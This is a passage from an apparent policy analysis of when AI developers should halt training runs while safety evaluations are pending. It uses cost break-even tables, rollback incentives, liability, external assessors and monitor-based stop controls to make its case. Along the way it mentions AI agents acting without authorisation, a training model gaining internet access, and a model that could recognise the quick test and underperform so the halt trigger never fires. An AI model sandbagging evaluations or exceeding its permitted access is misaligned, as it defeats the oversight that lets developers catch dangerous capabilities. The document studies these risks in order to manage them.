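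A rival's release can also make a bad result matter less. AiNews quotes a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework that lets the company, after rigorous checks, adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A result that would have stopped a run one month might then not stop it the next. But OpenAI halted the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, according to The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws*, which is good evidence that a test result can change a decision even when the delay is embarrassing.

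### Estimating p

Many bad results don't lead to a rollback. A developer can often keep the model and add safeguards, as OpenAI did with Astra. The only rollback that OpenAI or Anthropic has described in detail undid three days of Mythos Preview training, and it happened because staff noticed odd habits in the model's output.

A developer can estimate p from a forecast. Suppose the threshold is 50 points on a hacking test and a quick test puts the current model at 38. If the score rises by half a point a day, the forecast for the end of a 14-day lag is 45. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 6 points, the chance that the model has crossed the threshold by then is 20%. If the developer expects to roll back in a quarter of such cases and add safeguards in the rest, p is a quarter of 20%, or 5%.

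A record with no rollbacks is only weak evidence that p, the chance of a rollback, is low. If a developer had completed 20 similar assessments without a rollback, p could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence bound). This uncertainty seldom matters when delay is expensive. In the example, raising p from 0.05 to 0.14 lowers the break-even from $178 million to about $157 million, a smaller change than the uncertainty in D produces. The uncertainty in p matters most when D is near zero and r is high, because the costs of continuing and halting are then similar.

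### Estimating U

The least certain term in the rule is U. It is easier to judge in parts:

U = chance that the model becomes dangerous during the lag × chance that a dangerous model then does serious harm × size of the harm

For a model with a 20% chance of becoming dangerous, the table shows how likely serious harm would have to be, if the model did become dangerous, for a halt to be worthwhile.

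| Size of the harm | Break-even chance if D = 0 | Break-even chance if D = $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 23% | 89% |
| $10 billion | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| $100 billion | 0.23% | 0.89% |
| $1 trillion | 0.023% | 0.089% |

For a harm of $1 billion, few developers would think the chance over two weeks was high enough to justify a pause. For harms of $100 billion or more, a developer can justify continuing only if it is confident that its containment fails less than about once in a hundred such cases, and no developer has enough experience to show that.

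Known incidents are a poor guide to U because a halt would have prevented only some of them. It would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during an evaluation. The September incident counts toward U because the model was in training when it got internet access and, as InfoCom reports, used a public chatbot. A thief can also steal a stored checkpoint during a halt, so U includes only the extra danger of a thief getting a newer version.

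The Straits Times reported that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each spent $500,000 on checking and repairs, the total would be about $50 million. Even if all the incidents had come from training and fallen within one 14-day lag, this would only slightly exceed the lower break-even of $45 million and would be far below the upper one of $178 million. Harm of the kind seen so far therefore justifies a halt only when delay costs little. The stronger case for halting depends on a rare and much larger harm.

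One objection is that nobody can quantify the expected harm from a catastrophe. If the harm might be the loss of human control over AI, multiplying a tiny, made-up probability by an enormous loss can justify any number of halts. The break-even probability makes this easier, because the developer only has to judge whether the chance is above or below about 1%, but experts disagree even about that. In August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its own safeguards, and four days later OpenAI announced it had paused some of its training. Amodei believes that with the right choices developers can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown.

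A better reply is to keep the largest harms out of the calculation by setting a limit on danger that no saving justifies crossing, and using the cost rule only below that limit. OpenAI's 2025 framework does this at the Critical level, where it requires safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release the model. Staff may not weigh that requirement against the cost of a halt. A developer still needs a test result to know whether a model has reached the limit, so it has to allow for the lag when it sets its alert level.

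U also depends on the developer's safeguards. Suppose U is $60 million, delay costs nothing, and a halt costs $50 million, so the developer should halt under the rule. If $10 million of monitoring over the 14 days cuts U to $20 million, continuing costs $35 million, including the $5 million expected cost of a rollback, which is less than the cost of halting. A developer will halt too often if it compares halting only with training without safeguards, and too rarely if it overestimates how well its safeguards work.

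### Who pays

The developer pays for a halt, while other people bear much of the harm if training continues. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of any harm its model does would save money by halting only if U were above $1.78 billion, ten times the break-even value.

The gap may be even wider, because some of D is a loss only to the developer. If a customer buys from a rival during a halt, the developer loses revenue that the rival gains. If all of D were like this, society's break-even would be the $45 million cost of the idle chips, and a developer that considered only profit would continue in every case between $45 million and $1.78 billion.

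Society also loses benefits such as useful research or cheaper services when a better model arrives late. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much benefit the world would lose per unit of time if developers stopped or slowed frontier training, and said he had not seen great analysis of this. A model that helps to cure a disease a few weeks earlier could be worth more to the public than its developer earns from it, so the public loss from delay might exceed D. When one company halts for two weeks, however, customers can usually buy something nearly as good elsewhere, and the larger harm to the public may be that a less careful rival moves ahead.

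Competition will probably raise D over time. 80,000 Hours argues that if one company's AI could do all the work of AI research, a rival that paused for a month might fall several months behind. If D rose from $10 million to $30 million a day, the break-even would rise from $178 million to $444 million. Faster progress would also raise U, because the model would change more during each lag, so it's unclear whether this would favor continuing or halting.

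Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. If a halt helps a company keep skilled staff, an estimate based on lost sales overstates its cost.

Legal liability can shift some of the harm back to the developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that its attorney general alleged the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harms caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. He and thezvi both think liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so one with $100 billion would bear at most a tenth of a $1 trillion harm. Courts also act after the harm is done, and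 a victim may struggle to show which company's agent was responsible.

The alternative is to give someone outside the company a say in the decision. Amodei proposes that the government should be able to block internal training that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland expects disputes about such judgements but thinks this power is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits for everyone else. A regulator would need its own estimates of U and of what the public would lose from a delay, but would depend on the company for much of the evidence.

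### Reluctance to discard training

The rule assumes that the developer will roll back the model when the result calls for it. After weeks of further training, staff may not want to. They may be attached to the work they have done, but they also have a financial reason to avoid a rollback. Before the assessment, a 5% chance of a $241 million rollback had an expected cost of $12 million. Once a bad result arrives, the developer faces the full $241 million, which is the cost of repeating 14 days of training and releasing the model 14 days late.

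A developer that expects to skip some of its planned rollbacks should include the expected harm in U. Suppose it would carry out only half of them, and that keeping a model it should have discarded does $5 billion of harm on average. With p at 0.05, this adds 0.05 × 0.5 × $5 billion = $125 million to U. If U was otherwise $100 million, it rises to $225 million, which is above the break-even of $178 million, so the developer should halt. Halting avoids the problem because there is little new training that the developer would be reluctant to discard.

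Agreeing in advance how to respond to each evaluation result helps only if the people making the decision aren't responsible for meeting the release date. Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, with oversight from a board committee. Leadership therefore has the first power to refuse and is also under the most commercial pressure. A stronger arrangement would require the board committee's agreement before leadership could overrule a planned rollback.

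Outsiders can make it harder to abandon a plan quietly. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of assessors, including METR, which will study alignment and monitoring with a focus on the company's largest RL run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the terms for Apollo Research, which is placing a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. The team will see training checkpoints and records of how staff intervened in training, which should let it check whether a promised rollback took place, though none of the assessors can order one. OpenAI may ask the team to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. The team can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently.

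### Mixed rules

Most developers can continue a run by default and halt only when an early sign shows that U has risen. The sign has to come much sooner than the result of the slow assessment.

Monitoring provides one kind of sign, and a developer can keep training while stopping any activity that a monitor flags. ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI's "Control Room" can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. OpenAI built the control into the system that runs its models, so research teams don't each have to add their own. Stops like this reduce U with little disruption to training, but they work only if the monitor notices the problem and someone acts on it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Fixing the trigger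 beforehand leaves less to the judgement of whoever is on duty.

The other kind is a score on the daily quick test at which the developer halts, which the developer can calculate from the decision rule. This example keeps the earlier assumptions, including D at $10 million, and also assumes that crossing the threshold of 50 during the lag would cause an expected harm of $500 million, for example a 0.5% chance of a $100 billion loss.

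| Quick-test score | Forecast after 14 days | Chance of crossing | U | Break-even harm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 45 | 20% | $101 million | $178 million | Continue |
| 40 | 47 | 31% | $154 million | $172 million | Continue |
| 41 | 48 | 37% | $185 million | $168 million | Halt |
| 44 | 51 | 57% | $283 million | $156 million | Halt |

The trigger is therefore 41. It would be 38 if the expected harm from crossing were $1 billion and 47 if the harm were $200 million, so a fivefold difference in estimated harm moves the trigger by nine points, or 18 days of training at the normal rate. At $100 million the developer would never halt, because waiting would cost more than crossing, even if crossing were certain.

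### A run from first checkpoint to decision

A developer applies this rule to a 90-day run. Testers run the quick test daily and start a slow assessment every 14 days while training continues.

| Day | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The quick test gives 22 | Send the first checkpoint to the testers and continue |
| 24 | The slow result for day 10 is 23 | Send the second checkpoint and continue |
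| 38 | The slow result for day 24 is 30, against 29 on the quick test | Send the third checkpoint and continue |
| 45 | The quick test gives 39.5 | Continue, and add a new set of long programming tasks |
| 47 | The quick test gives 44 | Halt, send this checkpoint to the testers and start work on safeguards |
| 57 | The safeguards are ready | Resume training |
| 61 | The slow result for day 47 is 46 | Continue with the safeguards in place |

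The first two slow results are each within a point of the quick test, which gives the developer some reason to trust the trigger. On day 47 the score has risen 4.5 points in two days, probably because of the new tasks. The assessment of the day-38 checkpoint is still under way, but it doesn't cover later training, so the testers switch to the new checkpoint.

The developer can resume training before the result arrives on day 61. Suppose the safeguards, such as tighter isolation and a better monitor, reduce the expected harm from crossing from $500 million to $100 million over a full 14-day lag. By day 57, four days of the lag remain. Even if the model were certain to cross, U for those days would be about $29 million, below the break-even of $37 million, so resuming is the better choice under the rule. If the result then forced a rollback, the developer would lose four days of training and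 time, worth $69 million.

The halt lasts 10 days and costs $136 million. Halting for each of six slow assessments during the run would have taken 84 days and cost $1.14 billion. Without a halt, the model would have crossed the threshold on about day 55 at its old rate of improvement, two days before the safeguards were ready, or on about day 49 at the faster rate seen after the new tasks.

The developer could also have removed the new tasks on day 47 and let the rest of the run continue. This would have cost less, but only testing could show whether those tasks had caused the jump. A sensible version of the rule would allow a partial hold when the cause is clear and otherwise require a full halt.

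The rule depends heavily on the accuracy of the quick test. If the model recognises the test and underperforms, the trigger may never go off, so the slow assessments continue while the scores are low. If the test overstates the model's ability, the developer halts unnecessarily. At $136 million a halt, one false alarm in every five runs would add about $27 million to the average cost of a run. The developer can reduce that cost by having other work and most of the safeguards ready before the score gets near 41.
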